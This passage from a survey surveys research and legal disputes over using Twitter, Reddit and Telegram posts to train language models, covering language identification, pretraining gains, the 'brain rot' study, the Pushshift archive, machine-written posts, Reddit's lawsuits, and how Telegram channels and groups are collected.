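All eight tools did worse on tweets than on formal text, and langid.py, which Blodgett's team had tested nine years earlier, scored best on tweets. The two test sets contain different languages, so informal writing may not explain the whole drop. But the newer tools' higher scores on formal text didn't carry over to tweets.

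Tweets that mix languages gave even worse results. On a separate set of sentences that switch between two languages, the best tool correctly identified both languages in only 16% of Basque-Spanish sentences, its strongest pair. An English filter could easily discard such text.

Ojo and colleagues found that language identifiers still perform poorly on tweets. They didn't divide the English tweets by dialect, so their results don't show whether African American users still lose more tweets to filtering than white users do.

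### Gains from training on posts

Bashlovkina and colleagues tested how training on social media posts affects a model's ability to interpret other posts. They first compared tweets and Reddit posts with ordinary web pages from the same five months of 2020. The vocabularies differed greatly, and the posts' vocabulary changed about twice as fast from month to month.

They then built a corpus of 6 billion posts, all from 2022. Of these, 51% came from Twitter, 26% from Reddit, 23% from Facebook and 0.1% from Telegram. They excluded posts with images, videos or links, because the text alone might not make sense. Their benchmark, SMILE, has 11 tasks, such as recognising irony in a tweet, predicting its emoji or writing a title for a Reddit post. The benchmark's material dates from 2015 to 2020, so the training corpus couldn't contain the test posts.

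The researchers changed the pretraining text separately from the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer trained on web pages may keep "something" whole but break "sumn" into fragments, so the model has to build the word's meaning from those pieces. All the models in the table had 220 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Training | Average score out of 100 | Gain |
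|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and model both trained on C4 | 62.4 | |
| Tokenizer trained on posts, model on C4 | 64.2 | 1.8 |
| Tokenizer trained on C4, model on posts | 65.2 | 2.8 |
| Both trained on posts | 66.1 | 3.7 |
| C4 tokenizer, model trained on C4 and then on posts | 64.7 | 2.3 |

When the researchers fine-tuned their best model 12 times, its average score had a standard deviation of only 0.14, so random variation is unlikely to explain these gains. The separate gains from the new tokenizer and the new text add up to 4.6 points, but using both added 3.7, presumably because they partly solve the same problem. The tokenizer helped most with recognising emotions in tweets, where it alone added 6.1 points, but it slightly lowered the score for writing Reddit titles.

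The last row shows that continuing to train an existing model on posts gave about 80% of the gain from pretraining on posts from scratch, with half as many posts. This matters to developers who don't have the resources to pretrain a new model.

Posts worked best combined with web pages. The best model scored 66.6 after training first on C4 and then on posts, which made up 80% of its data. A model with only 20% posts scored 66.3, so a modest share was enough for most of the improvement. The platform made little difference, since a model trained only on tweets did almost as well across the benchmark as one trained on the full mixture.

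The best model also scored within 0.2 points of a model with no special training on posts and 50 times as many parameters. Bashlovkina and colleagues suggest that much larger models may have less trouble with informal language. Social media content made up half of the pretraining text for Google's PaLM, which has up to 540 billion parameters.

### Losses from training on junk posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* whether training on trivial tweets makes a model worse at other things. They took models that could already follow instructions, continued pretraining them on tweets, and then briefly instruction-tuned them, which means fine-tuning them on examples of requests and good answers. The tweets came from a collection of a million posts from 2021 to 2023.

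They defined junk in two ways and built a matching control set for each:

| Definition | Junk | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Fewer than 30 tokens, with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes | More than 100 tokens, with no likes, retweets, replies or quotes |
| Content | Clickbait, conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims or showing off | Accurate, thoughtful or educational |

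GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the tweets by content. Its labels agreed with three human readers' labels 76% of the time. Each set had 1.22 million tokens, and the training was the same throughout, so differences between junk and control should come from the text.

The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. In the reasoning test, the model answers hard school science questions after being told to think step by step. In the long-context test, it has to find and combine facts scattered through about 4,000 tokens of text. The last two rows are extra controls with the same amount of training.

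| Text in continued pretraining | Reasoning | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Engagement control | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Engagement junk | 57.2 | 71.0 |
| Content control | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| Content junk | 67.7 | 86.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |

Popular short tweets did more harm than tweets with poor content. In its wrong answers on the reasoning test, the model had often stopped reasoning and simply named an option. Training on very short texts plausibly explains part of this, but not all of it. When the researchers selected tweets by length alone, the model trained on junk scored 10 points below the control on reasoning, compared with 16.6 points below when they selected by popularity alone. On long-context tasks, selecting by length produced the larger gap, 16.9 points compared with 13.7 for popularity.

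Training on ordinary web pages from C4 lowered the reasoning score by almost 11 points, as much as training on random tweets did. About half of the 20-point fall after engagement junk might therefore come from training a finished model further on any new text, although the engagement control caused a smaller fall. The long-context result is clearer, since web pages lowered that score by less than 4 points and random tweets by more than 17.

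Llama 3 8B was also the most sensitive of the four models in the main experiment. Qwen3 4B, a newer and smaller model from Alibaba, scored 90.3 on reasoning after the engagement control and 86.4 after the junk, and its long-context score fell by less than a point. The paper's most striking claim is that junk gives models "dark traits", but this effect varied even more between models. Llama's psychopathy score on a personality test rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after engagement junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after the control tweets. Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size, scored only 1.1 after the same junk.

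The long-context gap between junk and control shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3 when the learning rate was cut to a tenth, which makes each update to the model smaller. But the model also learned less from the tweets.

### Attempts to undo the damage

Xing and colleagues tried several repairs on the Llama model that had trained on engagement junk. They first had it criticise and revise its own answers, which raised its error rate. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the criticism instead, after six rounds the model skipped steps about as rarely as the original model did. This isn't much of a cure, because GPT-4o-mini was also correcting facts and logic.

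They then trained the damaged model further. More instruction tuning worked better than more pretraining on either C4 or the control tweets. Even with 50,000 instruction examples, containing 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the best repaired models scored 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below it on long context. The gaps before repair were 20 and 22.9 points, so the models regained most of the lost long-context ability but little of the lost reasoning ability.

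The researchers conclude that the junk had changed the model deeply. But they tried only small repairs, using at most 2.4 million tokens of clean pretraining text, and a developer could use thousands of times as much.

### Why both results can hold

SMILE measures how well a model understands short informal posts, while the brain-rot tests measure how well it works through a problem or keeps track of a long text. Training on tweets could improve the first ability and weaken the others in the same model. Neither team ran the other's tests, so nobody knows how large that trade-off would be.

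The training also differed. Bashlovkina's team trained their best model from scratch on billions of posts of every kind, with web pages making up a fifth of the data, and then fine-tuned it on each task before testing it. Xing's team took models that were already trained and trained them a little further on tweets chosen from the extremes. Their random tweets, which are closer to what a developer would collect, did less harm than the junk tweets chosen for engagement but still reduced both scores.

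Xing's sets were small, which makes it hard to predict what would happen in a real update. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), a study of keeping models' knowledge current, used sets of 6 billion and 40 billion tokens, about 5,000 and 33,000 times as much text as each of Xing's sets. More junk might do more damage, or mixing it with a broad range of other text might prevent the damage.

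Xing and colleagues varied the proportion of junk. With 20% engagement junk, Llama scored 71.2 on reasoning and 89.7 on long context, almost the same as with none. At 50%, the scores fell to 69.3 and 80. But the rest of each mixture was control tweets, so the experiment doesn't show how much junk can be included without harming a model when the rest is books, code and web pages.

Larger models may also be affected. Llama 3 70B scored 5 points lower on the hard science questions after training on engagement junk, this time when tested without instructions to think step by step. The researchers compared it only with the original model, not with one trained on control tweets, so some of the loss could come from further training of any kind. No one seems to have independently replicated the brain-rot results yet, either on models of this size or with a realistic mixture of text.

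## Reddit: archived discussion threads and the dispute over who may use them

About a quarter of the posts in Bashlovkina and colleagues' training corpus came from Reddit, a discussion site that more than 100 million people use each day. Its members write in topic communities called subreddits, reply to one another in branching threads and vote posts up or down. For years, anyone could download nearly all of these discussions from a single archive, which made Reddit a main source of text for training chatbots. Reddit now sells access to its posts and has sued companies that it accuses of taking them without paying.

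### The Pushshift archive

Every Reddit comment replies to either a submission (the opening post) or another comment, so a program can rebuild the whole conversation. The subreddit indicates the topic, and the score (upvotes minus downvotes) roughly shows how readers received each comment. Reddit slightly alters the displayed scores to confuse spam bots.

Jason Baumgartner's Pushshift project began collecting Reddit posts through the site's API in 2015 and also collected earlier posts, going back to 2005. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) reports 652 million submissions and 5.6 billion comments from 2.9 million subreddits up to April 2019. Researchers could download the posts in monthly files or search them through Pushshift's own API, which returned five times as many items per request as Reddit's.

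Each comment record includes the identifiers of the comment's parent and of the submission that started the thread, along with the time Pushshift copied the comment. A score copied a minute after someone posts misses nearly all the votes the comment later receives.

### Turning threads into dialogue examples

Zhang, Sun and colleagues at Microsoft released the chatbot DialoGPT in 2019, after training OpenAI's GPT-2 further on Reddit threads from 2005 to 2017. Their paper, *DialoGPT*, describes treating each branch of a thread, from the root to the branch's last reply, as one training example. The bus thread has two branches, one ending with Ana's "ugh, walking then" and the other with Carla's "mine came 10 min ago".

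The team dropped an example if:

- either the context or the response contained a web link
- the response repeated words at least three times
- the response contained none of the 50 most common English words, which suggested that it was in another language
- the response contained square brackets, which are often formatting code
- the context and response together had more than 200 words
- the response contained a phrase from a list of offensive language

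The DialoGPT team excluded many subreddits that were likely to be offensive. They also removed bland responses, defined as those in which at least 90% of the three-word sequences occurred more than 1,000 times in the data. This left 147 million exchanges with 1.8 billion words.

The rule about common words removes some casual English along with foreign text. Neither "ugh, walking then" nor "mine came 10 min ago" contains a word from a typical top-50 list, so the rule would probably have removed the whole bus thread from DialoGPT's training data.

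In one test, human judges tended to prefer replies from a version of DialoGPT to those Reddit users had written. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the real replies were erratic or relied on internet jokes that the judges didn't know. A high score in such a comparison may therefore depend as much on the Reddit replies as on the chatbot.

Henderson and colleagues at the voice-assistant company PolyAI kept far more of the archive. Their code, *conversational-datasets*, turns 3.7 billion comments from 2015 to 2019 into 726 million examples. It drops comments that are too long or too short, and those that contain only "[deleted]". PolyAI published the code instead of the text. The code splits the examples into training and test sets the same way every time, so different teams can compare results.

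PolyAI recommends testing a model by giving it a context and 100 possible responses, one real and the others taken from random conversations. Random guessing would pick the real response 1% of the time. With Reddit data, the test is easier than it looks because the conversations cover so many subjects. If the context is about the film *Airplane!*, a model can rule out most of the wrong responses by topic, without having learned how people reply to each other.

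### Missing posts

In 2018 Devin Gaffney and J. Nathan Matias reported in *Caveat emptor, computational social science* that Baumgartner's archive had substantial gaps, although he had advertised the original release as every publicly available Reddit comment. Some archived comments replied to a comment or post that was missing from the archive. Reddit also numbers its posts in sequence, so a missing number can indicate a missing post, though it may belong to a post that was never public.

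They judged the risk to be greatest for studies of individual users' histories or of networks of users, moderate for studies comparing how much people take part, and lower for machine learning that makes no claim to represent behaviour on Reddit.

Missing posts are a bigger problem for studies of users' histories than for chatbot training. If 1% of posts are missing at random, a context-response pair has a 98% chance of being complete (0.99²), which is good enough for training a chatbot. But a user with 100 posts has only a 37% chance of a complete history (0.99^100), so a study of such users would rely mostly on incomplete histories. Real gaps may also cluster in particular periods or communities, which would distort comparisons between them.

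According to Baumgartner and colleagues, this criticism led to better checks on the data. DialoGPT's developers used posts from the years that Gaffney and Matias examined, but a loss of this size would hardly affect a chatbot trained on 147 million exchanges.

### Whose conversations they are

A complete archive would still overrepresent young men. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The gap between the sexes has since narrowed, but in 2023 Pew still found that 27% of American men used the site, compared with 17% of women. These surveys include people who only read Reddit, so they don't show who writes most of the comments.

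Most subreddits are in English. For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) collected text in other languages from national communities such as r/bulgaria. This is convenient, but it favours people who want to discuss Bulgaria over those who use Reddit to talk about cooking or football.

Volunteer moderators set and enforce many of the rules in each subreddit, so a model trained on the whole site learns from communities with very different ideas of what is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues warned that, despite their filters, DialoGPT could produce replies that were offensive or agreed with unethical or biased statements. They released the model partly so that others could study the problem, but left out the code that generates replies.

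For *Just Say No* (2021), Baheti, Sap and colleagues had people label 2,000 Reddit threads, along with chatbot replies to them. Reddit users agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they answered but only 13% of the inoffensive ones. Chatbots such as DialoGPT were also about twice as likely to agree with offensive comments as with inoffensive ones.

One plausible explanation is that people who dislike an offensive comment often vote it down or leave without replying, so the replies come mostly from those who share its view. Deleting replies that contain offensive words doesn't solve this, because a reply like "exactly, well said" can endorse an offensive comment without using any.

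### Single posts or whole threads

*Dolma*, a pretraining corpus, draws on 378 million Reddit posts from Pushshift, dated December 2005 to March 2023. Reddit supplies 89 billion of the corpus's 3.1 trillion tokens, or about 3%.

Separate posts did best in the comparison of thread formats, for which each model was trained on up to 150 billion tokens. The main graph shows results on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description of an everyday situation.

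PolyAI's ranking test would have been a better way to choose a format for dialogue, since it at least measures how well a model matches a response to its context. A model trained only on separate posts has no direct examples of replies paired with their contexts, so the result is no reason to discard the threads when building a chatbot.

The team's filters took the corpus further from conversation:

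- Comments had to have at least 500 characters and submissions at least 400, which would remove all four messages about the bus.
- Comments needed a score of at least 3. The researchers note that low scores are more common deep in a thread, which is where people have gone back and forth the longest.
- The team excluded 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that contained a lot of adult material.

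*Dolma* adapted its filters from those of Henderson and colleagues but reversed the length rule. Henderson's dialogue pairs allowed at most 128 characters, and *Dolma* requires more than that, so no comment can satisfy both. The documents that remain average about 190 words, much longer than a typical chat message.

They also tested whether their toxicity filter treated varieties of English differently. Using comments from subreddits for particular places, they found that the share marked as toxic differed by less than 5 percentage points between any two countries. This suggests that the filter treats national varieties similarly, if people in a country's subreddit live there and are about as offensive as people elsewhere. They didn't compare dialects within a country, though Dodge and colleagues found large differences between such dialects in how much text C4's word list removed.

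### Machine-written posts

Collections of posts written after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may also contain machine-written text. Sun and colleagues estimated how much in their 2025 study *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, using posts from January 2022 to October 2024 on Reddit, the article site Medium and the question-and-answer site Quora. The table gives the share of posts that their detector classified as machine-written.

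| Site | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% |
| Quora | 2.06% | 38.95% |
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.45% |

The starting figures probably consist mostly of false alarms, since few people were posting machine-written text in January 2022. If p is the true share of machine-written posts, t is the share of them that the detector catches and f is the share of human posts that it wrongly flags, then

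share flagged = p × t + (1 − p) × f

If the detector wrongly flags human-written posts at Reddit's starting rate of 1.31%, the machine-written share of Reddit posts is p = (0.0245 − 0.0131) ÷ (t − 0.0131), where t is the share of machine-written posts the detector catches. This gives 1.3% if the detector catches 90% of them and 4% if it catches only 30%.

The lower catch rate is possible. Trokhymovych and colleagues had two language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, using a description of each person and sometimes examples of their past messages. They then tested several detectors on the results. OSM-Det, which Sun's team had developed, rated a random machine-written message as more suspicious than a random human one 60.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

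The researchers designed these imitations to match individual people, which made them harder to spot than much of the machine-written text online. Detectors also struggle with short messages, which may explain part of the gap between Reddit and Medium (2% versus 37%), though probably not all of it. This weakness makes the Reddit figure the least certain of the three.

Training a new detector on the imitations raised the score to 0.969. It scored only 0.714 on messages from Twitter accounts that had accidentally revealed they were AI-powered, so a developer can't rely on it to remove other machine-written posts from a corpus.

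In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich admitted that they had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, where people invite others to challenge their opinions. For months, they hadn't told the members. Anyone collecting the subreddit's threads during that time would have recorded the comments as human arguments, along with the genuine replies to them.

In September 2024, Robyn Speer announced that she would no longer update wordfreq, a set of word frequencies drawn partly from Reddit, Twitter and film subtitles. Her reasons were that generative AI had polluted the data and that Twitter and Reddit had closed off their archives. She doubted that anyone had reliable information about how people had used language since 2021.

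An older archive mostly avoids machine-written text. The Reddit posts in Trokhymovych and colleagues' dataset end in October 2018, so it is safe to treat them as human-written. The dataset's Telegram messages run as late as April 2025, so a few of the supposedly human ones could be machine-written. Older posts do go out of date, though, especially since vocabulary changes faster on social media than on ordinary web pages.

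### From a free archive to paid licences

In April 2023 Reddit announced that heavy users of its API would have to pay, and from July it charged $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month, and its developer closed it rather than pay about $20 million a year. Thousands of subreddits shut temporarily in protest.

Reddit's API terms were a larger obstacle to corpus builders than its prices. The terms forbid training a model on users' posts without permission from the rights holders, and X later added a similar ban. At 100 comments per request, fetching the 5.6 billion comments in Pushshift's 2019 count would have cost about $13,400, compared with $28 million for the same number of posts at X's current rate of $0.005 each.

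Reddit also cut off Pushshift in May 2023, saying that Pushshift had broken the API terms. Reddit later restored access for subreddit moderators, but not for researchers. Copies of the old files still circulate, and researchers use them. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) uses a version that covers the 20,000 largest subreddits up to December 2022. A newer version covers 40,000 subreddits.

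Reddit also gives academics access to data through Reddit for Researchers, a programme it began testing in 2024. It is meant for approved, non-commercial research, so a company can't use it to obtain training data.

AI companies with enough money can buy a licence from Reddit, which pays none of the proceeds to the people who wrote the posts. Reddit signed a licence with Google in January 2024, reportedly worth about $60 million a year, and another with OpenAI that May. When it went public in 2024, Reddit disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total over two to three years.

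### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, accusing it of scraping posts to train its Claude models. Reddit sued for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, interference with its servers (trespass to chattels), interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. It didn't claim copyright infringement.

Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, the lawyer Vivek Jayaram says that Reddit wanted to avoid copyright claims because they are harder to prove. Suing for breach of contract also gives Reddit an advantage, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement and doesn't excuse breaking a contract.

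Federal copyright law overrides a state-law claim if the claim concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and protects a right equivalent to those that copyright grants. A claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Judge Trina Thompson accepted that Reddit's content was the kind of work that copyright covers, but found an extra element in all five claims. In March 2026 she sent the case back to the state court.

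Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) explains that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claim of interference with contracts because Reddit based the claim on privacy promises it had made to its users, and copyright law doesn't protect privacy.

Thompson was deciding only which court should hear Reddit's claims, so the ruling conflicts less than it seems to with Judge Alsup's 2024 decision in the same federal district. Alsup was deciding whether X's claims could succeed, and ruled that X couldn't use contract law to stop Bright Data from copying users' posts. Federal courts must send a case back to state court if there is any doubt that it belongs with them, which made it harder for Anthropic to keep Reddit's case in federal court.

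Thompson also states in the order that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, such statements rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. One allegation is that Anthropic's bots made 100,000 visits. The state court still has to decide whether Anthropic agreed to the contract, whether Anthropic broke it, and what harm this caused.

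### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

In its second case, filed in New York in October 2025, Reddit (2025) sued SerpApi, which sells automated access to Google's search results; Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine; and the data companies Oxylabs and AWMProxy. According to the complaint, the scrapers disguised their programs as human users to get past Google's defences and took the Reddit extracts that appear in search results.

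Reddit relied mainly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. The technology in this case is SearchGuard, a Google system that uses puzzles and hidden checks to tell people from bots. Perplexity replied that buying scraped data isn't illegal. It also argued that too many steps separated it from the alleged wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026).

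On 31 July 2026 the court let most of the DMCA claims go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main findings:

- SearchGuard can count as an access control even though anyone can read the same results in a browser. The court compared it to a door that uses facial recognition to open for residents but not for other visitors.
- Some of the extracts were probably creative enough for copyright, since they ran to several sentences.
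- Perplexity could be liable itself, because Reddit alleged that it had set up and run the searches.

The court dismissed one DMCA claim because SearchGuard controls who can reach the text, not what they do with it. It also dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because it saw them as complaints about copying, which belonged under copyright law. Thompson had allowed claims with the same names in California, but there Reddit also accused Anthropic of breaking its user agreement and misrepresenting its compliance.

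At this stage, the court assumes that Reddit's allegations are true, so it hasn't yet found that anyone broke the law. The case concerns looking up posts to answer a question, not training a model on them, but if the court's reasoning holds, it could also apply to a developer who bypasses a bot check to collect training data.

Google had less success with a similar suit against SerpApi in California. A judge dismissed it in July 2026, with permission to refile, because Google hadn't described the terms of its licences, whereas Reddit had described its agreement with Google in detail. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that platforms with well-documented licences will find it easier to bring such claims.

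### Who owns the posts

The defendants and their supporters object that Reddit is charging for other people's writing. SerpApi's chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, described Reddit in a statement as the work of millions of people who had posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith" (PR Newswire, 2026). Mike Masnick, a long-standing critic of broad copyright claims, called the suit a threat to the open web in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025). In *serpapi*, Techdirt's collection of posts about the company, he adds that users hold the copyright in what they write and that SerpApi was scraping Google's site, not Reddit's.

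Masnick is right about users' posts. Under Reddit's user agreement, users keep ownership of what they write and give Reddit a broad, non-exclusive licence that it can pass on to others. Reddit also acknowledges this in its API terms, which require developers to get permission from the rights holders before training on posts.

The New York court still found grounds for Reddit to sue. Reddit owns tens of thousands of posts that it wrote itself, and the DMCA lets "any person injured" bring a claim, not only copyright owners. The court accepted that Reddit might have lost licence fees, because Perplexity had less reason to pay for posts it could get through SerpApi.

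It also accepted that scraping could damage Reddit's reputation by undermining its delete button. People discuss addiction, fertility and mental health on Reddit partly because they can delete their posts later, but they can't delete a scraper's copy. Of Reddit's arguments, this comes closest to protecting users. However, deleting a post doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, whether the developer scraped the post or paid Reddit for it.

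The ruling could also limit what authors can permit. Ana can let a developer copy her question about the bus, but her permission may not entitle the developer to bypass a bot check to reach it.

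## Telegram: collecting from public channels and groups

X and Reddit charge developers who want to read posts in bulk. Telegram, a messaging app with about 950 million users, lets programs read its public chats for free, although its terms now forbid using this data to train AI. Researchers have downloaded billions of messages, but most come from channels, where only the administrators can write.

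### Channels, groups and private chats

In a Telegram group, every member can write, and a group can have up to 200,000 members. A channel can have any number of subscribers, but only its administrators can post. Groups and channels can both be public or private. Anyone with an account can read a public group without joining it, but they need an invitation to read a private one.

A channel can also have an attached discussion group. According to Telegram's *Focused Privacy, Discussion Groups, Seamless Web Bots and More*, each new post in the channel then appears in the group automatically.

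When a bus company posts "Route 14 isn't running today" in its Telegram channel, subscribers can't reply there, so the post alone gives a developer no context-response pair. If the company has attached a group to the channel, subscribers can reply in the group, and the developer needs to collect that group too to get their replies.

Even in a group, Telegram records which message someone is answering only if they use the reply function. If Ben just types "nope, road's flooded" below Ana's question, a program has to infer from the order and timing of the messages that he was answering her.

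### What a program can read

Telegram has two interfaces for developers. The bot interface lets them run automated accounts, or bots, which people can add to their chats. The client interface is for building messaging apps, and a program that uses it logs in as an ordinary account with a phone number.

| Type of chat | Bot | Ordinary account |
|---|---|---|
| Public channel | New posts, if the bot is a member | Full history |
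| Public group | By default, only messages meant for the bot | Full history |
| Private channel or group | The same as above, if someone adds the bot | History, once the account has joined |
| Private conversation | Messages that people send to the bot | The account's own conversations |

Bots in Telegram groups run in privacy mode by default. In this mode, a bot receives only the commands addressed to it and the replies to its messages. A bot receives all messages if it is an administrator or if its developer has turned privacy mode off. People can also mention a guest bot in a chat without adding it. The guest bot receives the message that mentions it and, if that message is a reply, the message being replied to.

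According to Telegram's documentation, only ordinary accounts, not bots, can use *messages.getHistory*, the request that returns a chat's past messages. A bot can therefore collect only messages sent after it joins a group.

An ordinary Telegram account can retrieve message history from the beginning. *TeraGram* (Golovin, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection downloaded through the client interface between May and November 2025. Its oldest messages date from September 2015.

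### Exporting a group by hand

Researchers can also collect a group's messages without writing a program, because Telegram's desktop app can export a chat's full history. Trokhymovych and colleagues used this function to collect the Telegram conversations for their social-bot dataset. They used Telemetrio, a website that ranks Telegram channels, to find the most-subscribed news and politics channels with open chat histories. On 10 April 2025 they exported 16 chats in 13 languages.

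They then arranged the messages into threads and sampled up to 200 people from each chat. Each person had to have taken part in at least 15 threads, so that there was enough of their writing to imitate. This method produces real exchanges, but it leaves out anyone who writes only occasionally. Someone also has to choose and export every chat, so it suits a small study better than a pretraining corpus.

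### Finding chats by following forwards

Telegram has no complete public directory of channels, as *TeleScope* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore start from a list of known channels, called seeds, and use forwarded messages to find more. When an administrator forwards a post from another channel, the copy normally names the channel it came from. Golovin and colleagues' program worked like this:

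1. It downloaded all the messages in the seed channels.
2. It noted which chats the forwarded messages had come from, and how many had come from each.
3. It downloaded the chat with the most forwards among those it didn't yet have.
4. It updated the counts with the forwards in that chat and returned to step 3.

This favours chats whose posts other chats often forward. Suppose a country has only eight public chats. Seven are channels, and the eighth, Bus 14, is a group where Ana and her neighbours talk. The table shows the posts that each chat has forwarded from the others.

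| Chat | Forwarded posts |
|---|---|
| News | 5 from Politics, 1 from Football |
| Politics | 3 from News, 4 from Economy |
| Economy | 2 from Politics |
| Football | 1 from Tickets |
| Tickets | None |
| Bus 14 | 6 from News |
| Recipes | 3 from Baking |
| Baking | 2 from Recipes |

The program starts from News, where it finds five messages forwarded from Politics and one from Football. It downloads Politics next and finds four messages forwarded from Economy, which puts Economy ahead of Football. If the researchers stop after three downloads, the whole corpus is about news, politics and the economy, although five of the country's eight chats are about other subjects.

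If they let the program finish, it adds only Football and Tickets. Recipes and Baking forward only from each other, so the program never reaches them. It also misses Bus 14, even though Bus 14 forwards more posts from News than any other chat does. The program traces forwarded posts back to their source, and no other chat has forwarded anything from Bus 14. Bus 14 is the only group, so the corpus contains no conversation without it.

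The choice of seeds can change this. Starting from Bus 14, the program would have found six chats, including the group itself. Following links as well as forwards would also help, for example if News had posted a link to Recipes.

Collections usually stop long before they run out of chats. Golovin and colleagues discovered 4.4 million channels and 161,000 groups, but downloaded only 16% of the channels and 6% of the groups. One plausible reason for the lower share for groups is that people forward announcements more often than conversational remarks, which would put groups lower in the queue.

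### Three large collections

*The Pushshift Telegram Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes an early large collection from the project that also archived Reddit. To get a more general picture of Telegram, La Morgia, Mei and Mongardini (2023) built *TGDataset* by starting from the ten most popular channels in each of 18 categories, such as sport, religion and fashion. TeraGram is the largest of the three.

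| | Pushshift | TGDataset | TeraGram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | About 250, on far-right politics or cryptocurrency | 180, in 18 categories | The 100 largest political channels on one ranking site |
| Channels | 27,801, including some chats | 120,979 | 711,782 |
| Groups | Included | None | 10,060 |
| Messages | 317 million | 498 million | 5.95 billion |
| Newest messages | November 2019 | July 2022 | November 2025 |

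Pushshift's collection is the smallest, but it may have the largest share of conversation. La Morgia and colleagues count 192 million of its messages as channel posts, so about 125 million, or 39%, come from groups. TGDataset excludes groups and the comments on channel posts. Only 1.4% of the chats downloaded for TeraGram are groups, but their share of the messages could be higher because a busy group can produce far more messages than a channel.

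Golovin and colleagues report that message numbers in TeraGram's groups can shift when someone deletes a message, so they matched each reply to its parent by time. If two messages arrived in the same second, the reply may be attached to the wrong one.

All three collections ended up differing from their seeds. Pushshift began with mainly English-language channels, but the accounts mentioned most often in its messages are mostly related to Iran. Of TeraGram's 100 seeds, 82 were in English, but in the finished collection 56% of the chats are in Russian, 15% in Persian and only 6% in English. In TGDataset, 36% of the channels are in Russian, 16% in English, 14% in Persian, 4% in German and 2% in Arabic.

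These figures partly reflect where Telegram is popular, but they can't show how many people use it in each language. A language whose channels often forward from each other will take up more of the collection than one with the same number of channels that rarely do.

Topics also differ by language. Golovin and colleagues found everyday topics such as books, fashion and music in the Russian and Persian chats, while the English topics included antisemitism and conspiracy theories. About 60% of the news links in a sample from the English chats led to sites that experts rate as unreliable. Golovin and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kinds of communities that use Telegram in the West. But many of their English seeds were channels about Donald Trump or the QAnon conspiracy theory, and following forwarded messages from those channels would lead to similar ones.

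TGDataset is a useful check because its seeds were more varied. La Morgia and colleagues classified 9,045 of its English channels by the news sites they linked to, and 2,748 (30%) linked mostly to extreme-right sites. The choice of seeds therefore can't fully explain the result. Dense forwarding among such channels could still exaggerate their share in both collections.

### Repeated text

Forwarding can add a lot of repetition to a dataset. In TGDataset, a network of 236 channels promoting a conspiracy theory called Sabmyk posted 1.2 million messages, only 65,602 of them distinct. A developer who kept them all would train a model on each text about 18 times on average.

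Only 53.7% of TeraGram's messages are unique, and Golovin and colleagues left the duplicates in. Some duplicates are ordinary greetings, while others are advertisements or bare links. Telegram also replaces messages with a notice when they break its rules. In the English chats, a notice about copyright infringement appears about 36.6 million times. The most common three-word sequence outside that notice, "one of the", appears 1.7 million times. A developer would have to remove the notices before training, or the model would learn the copyright notice as a very common English sentence.

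Registered bots are a smaller problem, since they wrote 0.14% of TeraGram's messages. That figure excludes posts that channel administrators generate with software, which a collector can't easily detect.

### Misinformation research and language models

Most of the large Telegram datasets come from researchers who study how information spreads. Baumgartner and colleagues offered theirs for work on extremism, protest movements and disinformation. Others have used TGDataset to study fake accounts and identify 17,829 channels that spread conspiracy theories. *Unraveling the Italian and English Telegram Conspiracy Spheres through Message Forwarding* (2024) started from known conspiracy chats and followed forwarded messages to 1,346 Italian and 634 English chats. A collection biased towards heavily forwarded posts suits this work because the researchers want to explain those posts.

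Telegram data is used less often for language modelling. According to Golovin and colleagues, a 2025 study used text from TeraGram to fine-tune language models and examine how their opinions change when they interact. A tiny share of Bashlovkina and colleagues' pretraining corpus came from Telegram. Some Persian corpora also use data from Telegram, which is popular in Iran despite a ban.

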